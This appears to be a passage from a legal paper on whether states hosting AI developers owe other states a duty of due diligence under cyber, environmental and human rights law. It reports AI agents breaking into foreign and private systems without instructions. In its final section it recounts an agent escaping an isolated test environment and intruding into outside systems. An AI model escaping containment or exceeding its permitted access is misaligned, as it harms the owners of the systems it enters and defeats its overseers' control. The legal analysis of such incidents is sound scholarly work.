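A has a duty because the hackers are using its territory, even if they are not there in person. Norway applies the duty equally when someone abroad uses servers in the country, and the Netherlands would ask a foreign government to shut down servers used in an attack, whoever was behind it. Ireland also includes operations by people within a state's jurisdiction. If a company in one country ran an AI agent on rented servers in another, both governments could have a duty.

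The operation must also affect a right that B has under international law. Private hackers do not normally breach international law themselves, so France asks whether the operation would have violated another state's sovereignty if the territorial state had carried it out. What violates sovereignty is disputed. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, the manual's editor, Schmitt (2020), describes two ways to violate it. A state can cause certain effects on another state's territory, or it can interfere with an inherently governmental function, such as holding elections or collecting taxes. Physical damage clearly counts as such an effect, and on the prevailing view so does a permanent loss of function.

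Most of the Tallinn experts would not count spying as triggering the duty if it does no harm to the target. The African Union disagrees, and *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that governments' published views do not support the experts. According to a July 2026 Lawfare article, governments hesitate because a strict rule would restrict their own operations abroad as well as protect their networks. Encrypting the files in Austria's example would probably trigger the duty, especially if the ministry could not work without them. If the gang had only copied the files, A might have had no duty to stop it on the experts' view, however valuable the secrets were.

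The consequences must also be serious. The experts borrowed this threshold from environmental law and conceded that it is unsettled, as some preferred "significant" or "substantial" harm. Several governments say that the harm need not be physical. Czechia cites interference with hospitals and other critical infrastructure, while Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption.

State A must have actual or constructive knowledge of the operation, meaning that it knew or should have known about it. The Tallinn experts accepted either. Norway explains that constructive knowledge is easier to establish when hackers use well-known malware than when their tools are sophisticated and new. New Zealand would require actual knowledge, if the duty binds states at all. A state's control of its territory does not by itself prove knowledge, as the ICJ held in Corfu Channel. In Austria's example, State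 B's notification removes most of the doubt about whether State A knew.

Finally, A must do what is feasible, though it need not succeed. Estonia's examples of feasible measures include warning the victim, sharing data, and investigating and prosecuting the hackers. Austria considers informing the victim the minimum. Canada would not expect a state with limited technical means to detect every operation, but would expect it to respond once it knew of one. A cannot use limited means as an excuse, because it refused to look.

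A state that breaches the duty may face countermeasures. France accepts this but says that such a breach alone does not justify the use of force. It is less clear what a proportionate countermeasure would be. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) questions whether hacking back (a cyber operation to stop the attackers) would be proportionate to a mere failure of care.

The manual's duty to act does not extend to general prevention. Most of the experts reasoned that a state cannot knowingly tolerate an operation that nobody has planned yet. They also thought a general duty would be an undue burden, because no government could defend against every possible threat, and they found no state practice to support one. They also rejected a duty to monitor networks.

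A state's lack of knowledge is a good argument against a duty to stop unknown attacks, but not against every duty to take preventive measures. A government may know that a particular group or company is dangerous before it knows of any particular attack. Under Ireland's 2023 statement, a state that is aware of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend a harmful operation must take reasonable steps to prevent that operation.

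### Whether sovereignty requires intent

Ireland's wording presupposes that somebody intends the harm. In 2026 several AI agents broke into computer systems without instructions to do so. On the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026) lists incidents involving the AI company Hugging Face, a German website and an Australian government site. She then imagines a state that uses an AI model to defend its networks, and the model, without its operators' knowledge, mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. Whether the state has breached its obligation to respect sovereignty depends on whether that obligation includes intent or some other mental element. Van Benthem assumes that the obligation exists, which a few lawyers and at least one government have denied,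 and looks for its elements in states' published positions.

The general rules of state responsibility do not settle whether a breach requires intent, because the International Law Commission left that question to each primary rule. Schmitt argues that a violation of sovereignty does not require it. He imagines a state that uses an autonomous program to map a foreign system, seeking only information, but the program unexpectedly damages the system. In his view the state has violated sovereignty, since the rule depends on effects. He also argues that if an honest mistake excused the state, there would be no wrongful act and the victim would have to bear the loss. The less control a state has over its operation, the more reasonable it is for the state to bear the risk.

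Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, reaches a similar position by different reasoning. The behaviour of a machine-learning system can be so hard to explain that evidence of anyone's intention may not exist. He would therefore ask what harm was reasonably foreseeable when the state deployed the system. This test is slightly more lenient than Schmitt's view, under which even unforeseeable damage can breach the rule.

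The main objection to Schmitt's argument is that some areas of law excuse honest and reasonable mistakes. He acknowledges that the Tallinn experts accepted such an excuse for self-defence, and that its scope elsewhere is unsettled. His argument still seems stronger for intrusions by software, because a state that releases an autonomous program has chosen when to release it and how much to test it, while a state that makes a mistake under threat of attack may have had no time to check.

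The prohibition of intervention, by contrast, forbids a state from coercing another in matters that the other may decide freely, such as its elections or foreign policy. Schmitt reads this rule as requiring intent, because coercion means trying to deprive the other state of a choice. If a program disrupted a foreign election by accident, its operator's state would not have intervened, but it would probably still have violated the other state's sovereignty.

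For a private developer, intent matters indirectly. The company's agent does not itself violate sovereignty, because its conduct is normally not attributable to a state. But the due diligence duty protects the victim's rights, so the test is whether the intrusion would have violated them if a state had carried it out. If a violation of sovereignty required intent, an unintended intrusion would not meet this test, and the host state would have no duty to stop it. On Schmitt's view, an unintended intrusion could meet the test, and the host state would have to act once it knew of the intrusion and the harm was serious enough.

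In 2018 the United Kingdom's attorney general denied that there was any specific rule of sovereignty for cyber operations beyond the prohibition of intervention, which requires coercion. An AI agent that autonomously entered a foreign ministry's network would hardly be coercing anyone, so under the UK position even a state that operated the agent might not have violated either sovereignty or the prohibition of intervention.

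### Norm 13(c)

The UN's version of the duty comes from a group of governmental experts that negotiated its reports by consensus. Under norm 13(c) of the group's 2015 report, states "should not knowingly allow" anyone to commit wrongful acts from their territory using information technology. The group listed this norm among eleven voluntary, non-binding norms of responsible behaviour, separate from its discussion of international law.

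Even in that discussion, states "must not" use proxies to commit wrongful acts, but only "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors do not use their territory for such acts. The negotiators evidently chose not to make the second an obligation.

A second report, in 2021, explained what the norm expects. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, summarizes the explanation. Once a state is aware of the wrongful operation, or another state has notified it in good faith, it is expected to take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the operation. The norm does not require a state to monitor all activity on its networks.

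A consensus report contains only what every participating government can accept, so it may call a norm "voluntary" even if customary law already imposes the same duty. Canada said in a footnote to its 2022 statement that agreement on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding one. But the United Kingdom said in 2021 that because states had called the norm non-binding, there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace.

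### Which states accept a binding duty

The statements that CCDCOE collects fall into four groups.

| Position on a legal duty | Governments and year of statement |
|---|---|
| It binds states | Austria (2024), Costa Rica (2023), Czechia (2024), Denmark (2023), Estonia (2021), Finland (2020), France (2019), Germany (2021), Ireland (2023), Italy (2021), Japan (2021), the Netherlands (2019), Norway (2021), Romania (2021), Sweden (2022), Switzerland (2021), the African Union (2024) |
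| States "should" act, with less clarity about legal force | Australia (2020), Poland (2022) |
| Undecided or unconvinced | Canada (2022), New Zealand (2020), Singapore (2021) |
| Not established as a binding rule | Israel (2020), United Kingdom (2021), United States (2021) |

Argentina also told a UN working group in 2020 that no such obligation existed for cybersecurity. China's 2021 statement uses mandatory language, under which no state "shall" knowingly allow its territory to be used in this way. But it protects other states' "national security or interests" rather than their rights, so it could cover lawful activity.

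Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, is not quite accurate in grouping Canada with Israel and the United Kingdom as states that call the due diligence obligation voluntary. Canada wrote of what a state is "expected" to do, which sounds voluntary, but added that it was still studying whether a binding rule existed.

Supporters of a binding duty derive it from sovereignty. They argue that a state that claims exclusive control over its territory must not let it be used against other states. Estonia also argues that without the duty, victims would be defenceless against operations they cannot attribute to a state. Japan and Switzerland likewise stress the duty's value when attribution is difficult.

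The United States says it has not found the state practice or the sense of legal obligation needed for a customary rule. Israel doubts that the duty carries over from environmental law. It argues that governments usually control or oversee polluting power plants, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralized, and computer emergency response teams co-operate voluntarily. New Zealand is concerned about the duty's scope and insists that states need not prevent all malicious use of their networks.

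The sceptics also have respectable legal arguments. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* explains that due diligence is a standard of conduct that must attach to some other rule. The Corfu Channel sentence may be too weak a basis, because Albania had conceded the point and the judges heard no argument on it. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the Court declined to say whether there was a general duty to prevent others' wrongs. Governments are also cautious because a binding duty with uncertain limits could expose them to countermeasures.

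In practice, the camps are closer than the table suggests. In May 2021 a ransomware gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American oil pipeline company. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was responsible, but that the gang was based in Russia and the authorities had "some responsibility to deal with this". In its formal statement that year, the United States also wrote that a state "must" take reasonable steps once another state has notified it of harmful activity, but it does not call this a legal obligation. A notified government that did nothing would therefore break international law in France's view but not in the United States' view, and the victim could lawfully respond with countermeasures only if France is right.

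It is difficult to say which view will prevail, because only 37 states have published positions on international law in cyberspace (Khotcholava 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*). The African Union's common position adds weight because it represents 55 member states, but it is weaker evidence than 55 governments acting on it would be. The International Law Commission, which took up due diligence as a topic in 2025, may clarify matters. UNIDIR reports that the Commission's special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, proposed in her first study in April 2026 to identify elements common to different fields, potentially including cyberspace.

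### The case for a duty to monitor

Okwori argued in November 2026 that a duty to monitor networks and infrastructure already follows from the duty to prevent cyber harm. In her account, states must be careful and vigilant so that others do not use their territory to plan or launch attacks, and monitoring is the most important step. This would considerably change the knowledge test, because a state with a duty to monitor could not excuse itself by saying that it never saw the attack.

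Her argument addresses a weakness in the present rule. A state that must act only on what it knows has some reason to know as little as possible. Constructive knowledge reduces this incentive, but the victim must still show what the state should have noticed. Among scholars, Buchan supports a broader duty in *Cyberspace, Non-State Actors and the Obligation to Prevent Transboundary Harm*. He divides it into an obligation of result to have adequate laws and institutions, and an obligation to use them with reasonable care.

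Privacy is the most serious objection. Okwori mentions it but leaves it outside her analysis, along with state capacity. A government that must watch all traffic has a legal excuse to read its citizens' messages, and *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* warns that authoritarian governments could use it to tighten control over people and companies. Talita Dias and Antonio Coco reply that monitoring can mean scanning for suspicious patterns without surveilling individuals, though the paper notes that this distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. Austria holds that due diligence neither requires constant monitoring nor excuses infringing human rights.

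Capacity is the other difficulty. The African Union accepts a binding duty but emphasizes that many developing countries lack the money and expertise to meet it in full. Rich states may choose not to act on what monitoring reveals, because disrupting one group of hackers may show other groups how the state detects them. Leaked documents suggest that governments have sometimes watched an operation and chosen not to stop it.

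Some states take intermediate positions. Costa Rica rejects a general duty to monitor but requires reasonable vigilance over networks, and gives cybercrime laws and an emergency response team as examples of diligent conduct. Austria would require a minimum of government infrastructure and capacity. Austria also says that the standard may change with technology, so better detection tools could expand what a state should have known. This seems preferable to a general duty to monitor because it asks more of governments with good tools without obliging any government to inspect all private traffic.

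These objections apply much less to supervising a few known companies. A regulator can require an AI developer to keep logs of its own agents and report break-ins without reading the public's correspondence or having the technical capacity to monitor a whole country's networks.

### What the law asks before harm occurs

In environmental law, a government must assess a risky project before it starts. A government that fails to do so can be in breach even if nobody proves any harm, as Costa Rica was when it built a road beside the San Juan River.

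Under the prevailing view in cyber law, a state's duty of due diligence begins when it knows, or should know, of a particular harmful operation. Before then, the more demanding governments expect states to have only basic laws, technical capacity and some vigilance, and do not require them to assess each risky activity. Costa Rica's statement on cyberspace treats the duty from the Corfu Channel case as breached only if harm results.

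Costa Rica also applies a second duty, the no-harm rule, to cyberspace. It includes non-physical harm, whether or not the activity that causes it is lawful. Norway similarly extends due diligence to the risk of transboundary harm from hazardous activities of any kind, although it says there is currently no legal basis for a general duty to prevent cyber operations. In 2023, *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* counted more than 25 states as accepting a binding duty, of which only Costa Rica and Norway invoked transboundary harm.

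Due diligence differs between environmental law and cyber law largely because environmental law developed around operators with known locations and permits, such as pulp mills, while cyber law has focused on hackers who hide from the authorities. Israel relies on this contrast to argue that the environmental duty does not extend to cyberspace. A frontier AI developer is more like a pulp mill, because the government knows where the company is and can demand information before a model's release, even if the harm reaches other countries through a computer network.

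## Whether existing law already binds states that host AI labs

No treaty specifically requires a state to stop its AI developers from harming other states. If host states already owe such a duty, it comes from customary law or from a treaty on another subject, such as human rights. Whether the duty exists depends largely on a dispute about due diligence that began long before AI.

Some lawyers regard due diligence as a free-standing duty. On this view, a state must take care that nobody uses its territory to violate other states' rights, whatever the activity. Others regard it only as a standard for how hard a state must try to meet some other obligation, such as the duty to prevent genocide. On this second view, due diligence does not bind a state unless such an obligation applies.

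Suppose an AI agent run by a company in one country scrambles another country's land registry, causing no deaths or physical damage. If due diligence is a free-standing duty, the injured state must show that officials in the host state knew or should have known of the danger and did not take reasonable steps. If it is only a standard, the injured state must first identify an obligation that the host state owed it. The best-established candidate is the duty to prevent environmental harm, which does not cover land registries.

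### A free-standing duty or a standard

Early cases differ on whether a state's duty to prevent harm to other states comes from specific rules or from a general principle. Britain was neutral in the American Civil War, but a private British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that captured and burned Union merchant ships for the Confederacy. In 1872 arbitrators ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million because it had not used due diligence over the *Alabama* and other ships. They were applying an 1871 treaty in which the two countries had agreed to specific neutrality rules that required due diligence. In the Island of Palmas arbitration of 1928, by contrast, Max Huber derived a duty to protect other states' rights directly from a state's sovereignty over its territory. The International Court of Justice stated the Corfu Channel duty in similarly general terms.

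In *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, Ridings (2026) writes that scholars have moved in recent decades from treating due diligence as a free-standing duty to treating it as a standard. The International Court of Justice seemed to agree in its 2025 climate opinion, which defined due diligence as a standard of conduct. But the Court also placed the duty to prevent environmental harm within the broader principle of the Corfu Channel case, and it did not say whether a general duty covers other kinds of harm. Ridings asks whether the Court has allowed for a general obligation not to harm other states' rights and interests, or has confined due diligence to a standard. The judges were asked about climate change, so the fact that they did not address other harms is weak evidence either way.

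Supporters of a general duty can cite governments as well as old cases. In a 2025 talk to the Council of Europe's legal advisers, Ridings said that the free-standing duty had revived in states' positions on cyberspace, many of which repeat the Corfu Channel formula. The Court also wrote in *Pulp Mills* that the duty to prevent originates in the due diligence required of a state in its territory. Ridings infers from this, in *La diligence due en droit international* (2024), the proposal that led to the Commission's study, that due diligence is wider than environmental protection. She also cites sceptics, including Riccardo Pisillo Mazzeschi, who in 2018 described due diligence as a concept that had gone from mysterious to overvalued.

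The choice is less stark than it looks, because a lawyer who thinks that due diligence must attach to another rule can attach it to the Corfu Channel duty, which is itself an obligation. The more important question for AI is how far that duty extends. As usually worded, it protects only other states' rights, which are narrower than their interests, and covers only acts that the territorial state knows about. Ridings points out that the French text of the judgment has no equivalent of the English word "knowingly", but this is unlikely to remove the knowledge requirement, since the judges spent much of the case on what Albania knew. Supervision of AI labs would need a broader duty that applies to lawful but risky activities before anything goes wrong, and that broader duty is the part that lawyers dispute.

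### The International Law Commission's study

The Commission may eventually answer the general question. Ridings proposed the topic in 2024 and named the development of AI, along with space law and global health, among the newer fields where due diligence is relevant. The Commission added the topic to its programme in May 2025 and appointed her special rapporteur, and the General Assembly took note that December. Her proposal suggests that she considers AI within the topic's scope, but a single clause in a proposal is not evidence of a rule.

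According to the International Law Commission, Ridings's first report, dated 4 March 2026, surveys the material from the late nineteenth century onward, discusses terminology and identifies the questions to examine. The Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) shows that members debated the report from 30 June to 6 July and that Ridings summed up the next day. The Commission did not send draft rules on the topic to its drafting committee, though it did so for other topics that session.

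The Commission's members were still working out where to begin. In his 6 July *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026), an Argentine member, said that environmental law has the most detailed practice, which makes it a tempting template for other areas. He warned that its rules might be extended to general international law only through distortion. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had discontinued its own study group on due diligence for lack of a workable method. Oyarzábal and other members, including Mathias Forteau and Nilüfer Oral, noted that treaties rarely use the term "due diligence", so the Commission must decide whether to count texts that express the idea in other words. Others stressed that a state's capacity should affect what it owes.

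Oyarzábal agreed with Ridings that it was too early to classify due diligence, but he proposed a way to arrange the concepts. He would treat a general rule against harming other states as the foundation. The duty to prevent would be its environmental version, with its own threshold of significant harm and its requirement of an impact assessment. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied. If the Commission adopted this scheme, a state hosting AI labs would owe the general duty, but a claimant could not assume that the threshold and the impact assessment requirement also applied. In the climate proceedings, several states argued that due diligence extends beyond the environment and has no threshold of significant harm. Oyarzábal said the Commission would have to reconcile any such view with its 2001 Prevention Articles.

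He also asked whether due diligence depends on territory at all. This matters for AI because a company can train a model in one country, run it on servers in a second and sell it in a third. He cited the Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) as an example of a less territorial approach. That resolution covers only the environment of places such as the high seas, so it is at most an analogy for AI.

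The International Law Commission adopted its chapter on due diligence on 28 July and issued its full 2026 report in September. Governments began discussing the report on 26 October, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). They had no draft rules on due diligence to accept or reject.

An answer from the Commission could take many years. It decided in 1970 to study harm from lawful activities separately from wrongful acts, and it finished the Prevention Articles in 2001. A finished text on due diligence may not mention AI developers. Ridings has excluded from the study the duties of companies, the application of due diligence in particular circumstances, attribution, causation and reparation. Another member, Mārtiņš Paparinskis, is studying compensation separately and presented his first report in July 2026. The Commission could therefore confirm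 a general duty and leave governments to argue over whether it covers a given AI lab.

### The duty to prevent harm

Lawyers who think a duty over AI labs exists now cannot wait for the Commission, so they have to build it from rules that states already accept. An argument from environmental law has these steps:

1. Under customary law, a state must use due diligence to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm in other states.
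2. Developing and releasing frontier AI models is such an activity, and it carries a risk of significant harm abroad.
3. The host state must therefore use due diligence to prevent that harm.

Courts have applied premise 1 mainly to environmental harm. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's first special rapporteur on harm from lawful activities, wanted its work to cover everything in a state's territory that causes damage elsewhere, but the Commission limited the work to the physical environment. The Prevention Articles therefore cover only harm through an activity's physical consequences, which excludes the scrambled land registry.

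Supporters can fairly reply that the Commission was choosing a manageable project and not defining the limits of custom, but this does not prove that custom goes further. Costa Rica applies the no-harm rule to non-physical harm in cyberspace, but very few other governments invoke the rule there at all.

The argument is stronger when the harm abroad is physical. If a terrorist uses a model's instructions to make a pathogen, people die as they would from poisoned water. The host state could still rely on the restriction in the Prevention Articles, but a court need not follow it. The court could instead ask whether the state had failed to control a dangerous activity that killed people across a border, and then how the activity caused the deaths would matter less.

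Even a broad duty would need a limit that excludes purely economic harm, for AI as for monetary policy. If cheap AI services put another country's call centres out of business, the host state has broken no rule, because states have no general right to protection from foreign competition. Limiting the duty to harm that affects a state's legal rights would exclude such cases and still cover the registry.

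Premise 2 raises the question of foreseeability. Due diligence does not depend on predicting the particular event, though a host state may argue that nobody, including the developer, can predict what a new model will do. If officials know that a riverside warehouse has no basin for contaminated water, their duty to act does not depend on knowing when a fire will start. After the intrusions of 2026, a host state can more plausibly claim that it could not foresee a harm that has never happened and that experts dispute than that it could not foresee another break-in by an AI agent.

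A state whose leading AI companies have publicly described a danger cannot easily plead ignorance of it. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton (2026) treat such warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The need for new efforts does not show that a duty exists today, but the warnings are evidence of what governments know. How much they prove depends on how specific they are. A report that a model can find and exploit flaws in power-station software gives officials something to inspect, whereas an executive's remark that AI could end civilization does not.

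Oyarzábal adds that states are expected to know more as technology improves. Governments that test frontier models would therefore find it hard to claim they did not know about the capabilities they measured. The climate opinion counts against avoiding tests to stay ignorant, at least for environmental risks, because the Court said that states must actively seek the information they need.

### The cyber duty

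An argument from cyber law avoids the problem of non-physical harm. Under a duty that many governments accept, a host state must take feasible measures to stop a private company's AI agent once it learns that the agent is disabling a foreign ministry's systems. Ordering the company to switch off the agent may be enough.

The United States and China, the main host states of frontier AI developers, do not agree on this duty. The United States says that the practice needed for a binding rule does not exist. Under the persistent objector doctrine, a customary rule does not bind a state that objected clearly while the rule was forming and has kept objecting. The American position may not meet this test, because questioning whether a cyber-specific duty has formed is different from rejecting the Corfu Channel duty. A court could therefore find that the United States was bound, though American officials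 could reasonably argue otherwise. China has used mandatory language about the use of its territory, so it would find it harder to deny a duty.

A more practical objection is that an agent may finish its intrusion before any official hears about it. Stopping the agent may still help if it has left a way into the system that others can use. The duty is also more useful from the second intrusion onward. Suppose a company reports that its agent has broken into two foreign systems but leaves the agent running with the same instructions and access. Officials who have read the report know of more than a general risk, and a court could reasonably treat the continuing deployment as the operation they must stop. Ireland's 2023 statement partly supports this view because it extends the duty to identifiable risks, although it refers to people who intend harm.

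This interpretation does not help the first state the agent harms, which would have to show that the host state should have acted before there was any intrusion to know about. Cyber law contains very little on that point.

The identity of the victim also matters. An intrusion that stops a foreign tax office from working interferes with a governmental function, so it probably affects the state's rights. If the agent breaks into a private retailer and copies its customer list, the intrusion is probably a crime under national law, but it is uncertain whether it violates the sovereignty of the retailer's state. The Corfu Channel duty applies only to acts that violate another state's rights.

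### The right to life and precaution

Human rights law could require a state to regulate AI even if no other state has suffered harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make this case for the danger of human extinction. In outline, the three Hong Kong law professors reason as follows:

1. The right to life obliges states to take active steps to protect people's lives.
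2. Under the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction when the harm could be irreversible.
3. Experts cannot rule out that AI will cause human extinction.
4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI to reduce that risk.

Human rights courts have established premise 1. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, which killed 39 people living nearby. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life, and that states must regulate any activity, public or private, that may endanger life.

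To support premise 3, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century comparable to all-out nuclear war. They concede that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely, but argue that any probability above zero is enough because the loss would be total.

Premise 2 is the weakest step. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precise content of the precautionary principle. It developed mainly in environmental and health law, where scientists usually have some evidence of how the harm would occur. Druzin and colleagues propose extending it to every existential risk, but they do not claim that any court has settled the point. Human rights courts have also tended to require more than a possibility of harm. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court said that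 police must act when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. In *Öneryıldız*, an expert report had told the authorities about the methane two years before it exploded.

Druzin and colleagues could answer that *Osman* concerned protection from a particular attacker, while a government has to regulate a dangerous industry before it can identify victims. That is right, and it supports a modest version of their conclusion, that a state probably cannot altogether ignore an AI danger its own scientific advisers regard as serious. But the state would have wide discretion over its response, and it could often point to something it had already done. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people can safely switch off certain systems. Druzin and colleagues doubt that such measures work in practice and say that the Act does not directly address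 extinction. A human rights court would be reluctant to decide between their assessment and the legislature's.

Precaution can also favour development, because if AI speeds up medical research, delaying it may lead to deaths too. The Rio Declaration calls only for cost-effective measures, so it is easier to use the precautionary principle to demand safety tests than a halt.

Human rights law is also harder to apply when the people at risk live abroad. The main global treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said that states must also regulate companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people in other countries. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had said something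 similar about environmental damage in 2017. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear climate claims by young people in Portugal against 32 other states, and the United States has long argued that the Covenant does not apply outside its own territory. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

Oyarzábal sees human rights bodies moving towards a duty on states to regulate businesses to prevent violations abroad. He thinks it is unsettled whether this is a primary duty of the state or a form of responsibility for assisting someone else's wrong.

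The territorial limits of human rights law matter least for extinction, which would also kill the host state's own residents, whom it undoubtedly has to protect. They matter much more if a model helps an attacker poison a foreign city's water, because the host state's residents are safe and the people in danger may have no human rights claim against that state.

### Customers abroad and released weights

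All three arguments become weaker when somebody other than the developer causes the harm. Suppose a customer in a second country uses an American lab's model to attack the hospitals of a third. If the model runs on servers in the United States, the attack uses American infrastructure, which is enough to trigger the duty under several governments' cyber positions. The lab can close the customer's account, and once officials know of the attack they can tell it to do so. If the model runs elsewhere, the only connection to the United States is that the product came from there. States are not normally responsible for what foreign buyers do with exported cars or chemistry textbooks.

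The *Alabama* case partly answers this question. A private shipyard built the ship, and its Confederate crew did the damage far from Britain. Britain still had to pay, because the 1871 treaty required governments to use due diligence to prevent the fitting out of ships they had reasonable ground to believe were meant for war against a friendly state. American diplomats had warned Britain about the *Alabama* before it sailed.

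The analogy is limited because Britain denied that the treaty's rules had been binding law at the time, and agreed only that the arbitrators should apply them. The shipyard had also built the ship for a particular war, whereas a general-purpose model has many lawful uses. The case supports a duty to act on specific warnings about a specific customer, but gives little support for a duty on a government that merely knows that some customers will misuse the product. The ordinary rule on complicity, Article 16 of the 2001 Articles, does not cover most of these cases either, because it makes a state responsible for knowingly assisting another state's wrongful act, and most dangerous customers are private.

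Some developers openly release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone can use to run a copy, which separates the host state even further from the harm. Users can then remove safeguards, and neither the developer nor the government can recall the copies. According to UNIDIR, due diligence in practice depends on a state having power over the source of a risk and knowing of or anticipating that risk. After release, the host state has little power over the source, and the country where a criminal runs the copy is better placed to stop the attack.

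Any useful duty on the host state would therefore have to apply before release. The cyber duty does not easily apply then, because there is no operation yet for the state to know about. The duty to prevent would fit better, because it already requires states to assess risky activities before they start, but a claimant would have to persuade a court that it covers AI. To get compensation, the claimant would also have to show a sufficiently direct link between the decision to allow release and an attack that a stranger later carried out with a modified copy. Developers could argue that publishing weights is closer to publishing research than to running a factory. That argument is strong for a small model but weak for one that tests have shown to be capable of serious attacks.

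### State practice

Governments have so far produced little practice on AI that could support a customary duty. Many regulate AI at home, but a domestic statute is evidence of a customary duty only if the government passed it because it thought it had a duty to other states to do so. Laws like the EU's AI Act have other evident purposes, such as protecting consumers.

Supporters reply that an existing rule need not form again for each new technology. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that the law of war applies to nuclear weapons, although most of its principles are older than the weapons. By the same reasoning, a general duty not to let one's territory be used against other states would cover AI agents even without state practice on AI. This argument works only if the general duty exists, so it cannot help a claimant in a court that regards due diligence as a standard rather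 than a duty. Israel and the United States have already asked for state practice specific to cyberspace and would presumably ask for the same on AI.

Governments have struggled to agree on due diligence even in cybersecurity, where the question is older. Digital Watch reported that, towards the end of a five-year UN process, the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that the draft text did not adequately reflect discussions of due diligence. Given that disagreement, a court would need some boldness to find an unwritten duty to supervise AI labs.

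### Where the case is strong and where it is weak

The case for an existing duty is stronger for some kinds of harm than for others. It is strongest when a company's AI agent is breaking into another state's government systems and the host government knows it. The victim state can identify which of its rights is at stake, and the host government can identify the company and has the power to stop it. The argument holds on either view of due diligence, because the Corfu Channel duty can supply the obligation. The main obstacle is that the United States might deny that this duty binds it.

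A claim over physical damage abroad is somewhat weaker, since the claimant may have to argue that the environmental duty covers a new kind of cause. If the host state knew about the operation that caused the damage, the claimant could rely on the cyber duty instead. A claim over data theft that causes no other damage is weaker still, because governments disagree over whether such spying triggers the cyber duty.

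Diffuse harms are even harder to address under existing law. Thousands of private users may distort a foreign election with propaganda written using a dozen companies' models, but private persuasion does not normally violate the foreign state's rights. The climate opinion's reasoning on cumulative harm offers little help because it relied on firm science, and governments have no comparable evidence on AI propaganda.

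The argument that existing law already binds these states is weakest for human extinction, the greatest potential harm, partly because its probability is disputed and partly because of the form the obligation might take. Ridings recalls a distinction drawn by James Crawford, the special rapporteur who completed the 2001 Articles on state responsibility. A state can breach a duty of due diligence through inaction alone, but it breaches an obligation to prevent an event only if the event also happens. The International Court of Justice interpreted the duty to prevent genocide in the second way. Such an obligation would be useless for extinction, since nobody would be left to invoke it.

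In the climate opinion, the Court treated a failure to exercise due diligence as a wrongful act in itself. If the same rule applied to AI, another government could complain about missing safeguards before any disaster occurred. That government would still have to convince a court that the danger was serious enough to require the safeguards.

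## What due care would require of a host state

It is still disputed whether host states must take due care over their AI labs. A court that accepted this duty would have to decide what officials should have done. With no AI treaty to apply, it would borrow from cases in which courts have already worked out how a government should supervise a private company. Those cases concerned air pollution, wastewater and seabed mining, so their rules would need some adapting to fit an AI lab.

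### Before a model runs

The state would first need laws that bind developers. In Pulp Mills the International Court of Justice required suitable rules and some vigilance in enforcing them, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber held that a company's contractual promises are not enough. These rulings count against the main federal measure in the United States, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. But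 the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Two weeks before the accord, advocacy organizations including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set enforceable standards. Their concern was American safety, but the Chamber's reasoning leads to the same conclusion.

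The state would also need to know about the riskiest work before it begins. The 2001 Prevention Articles require prior authorization for hazardous activities, and launch licences are likewise required in advance. For an AI lab, a licence required only at release would come too late. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment during an evaluation and broke into several outside systems, including the AI software platform Hugging Face. The agent was using two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype, and Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test. A rule requiring labs to test models before release would not have prevented this, because the harm occurred during a test.

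A host state should require labs to notify officials of training runs above a set size and of any test that gives an agent hacking tools or turns its safeguards off. The lab would explain how it has cut the test off from the internet, who is watching and how fast they can stop it, and officials would have a few days to object. Labs run far too many experiments for officials to approve each one. Customary law probably does not require such approval either, since the detailed procedure in the Prevention Articles has a weaker claim to customary status than the general duty to prevent harm.

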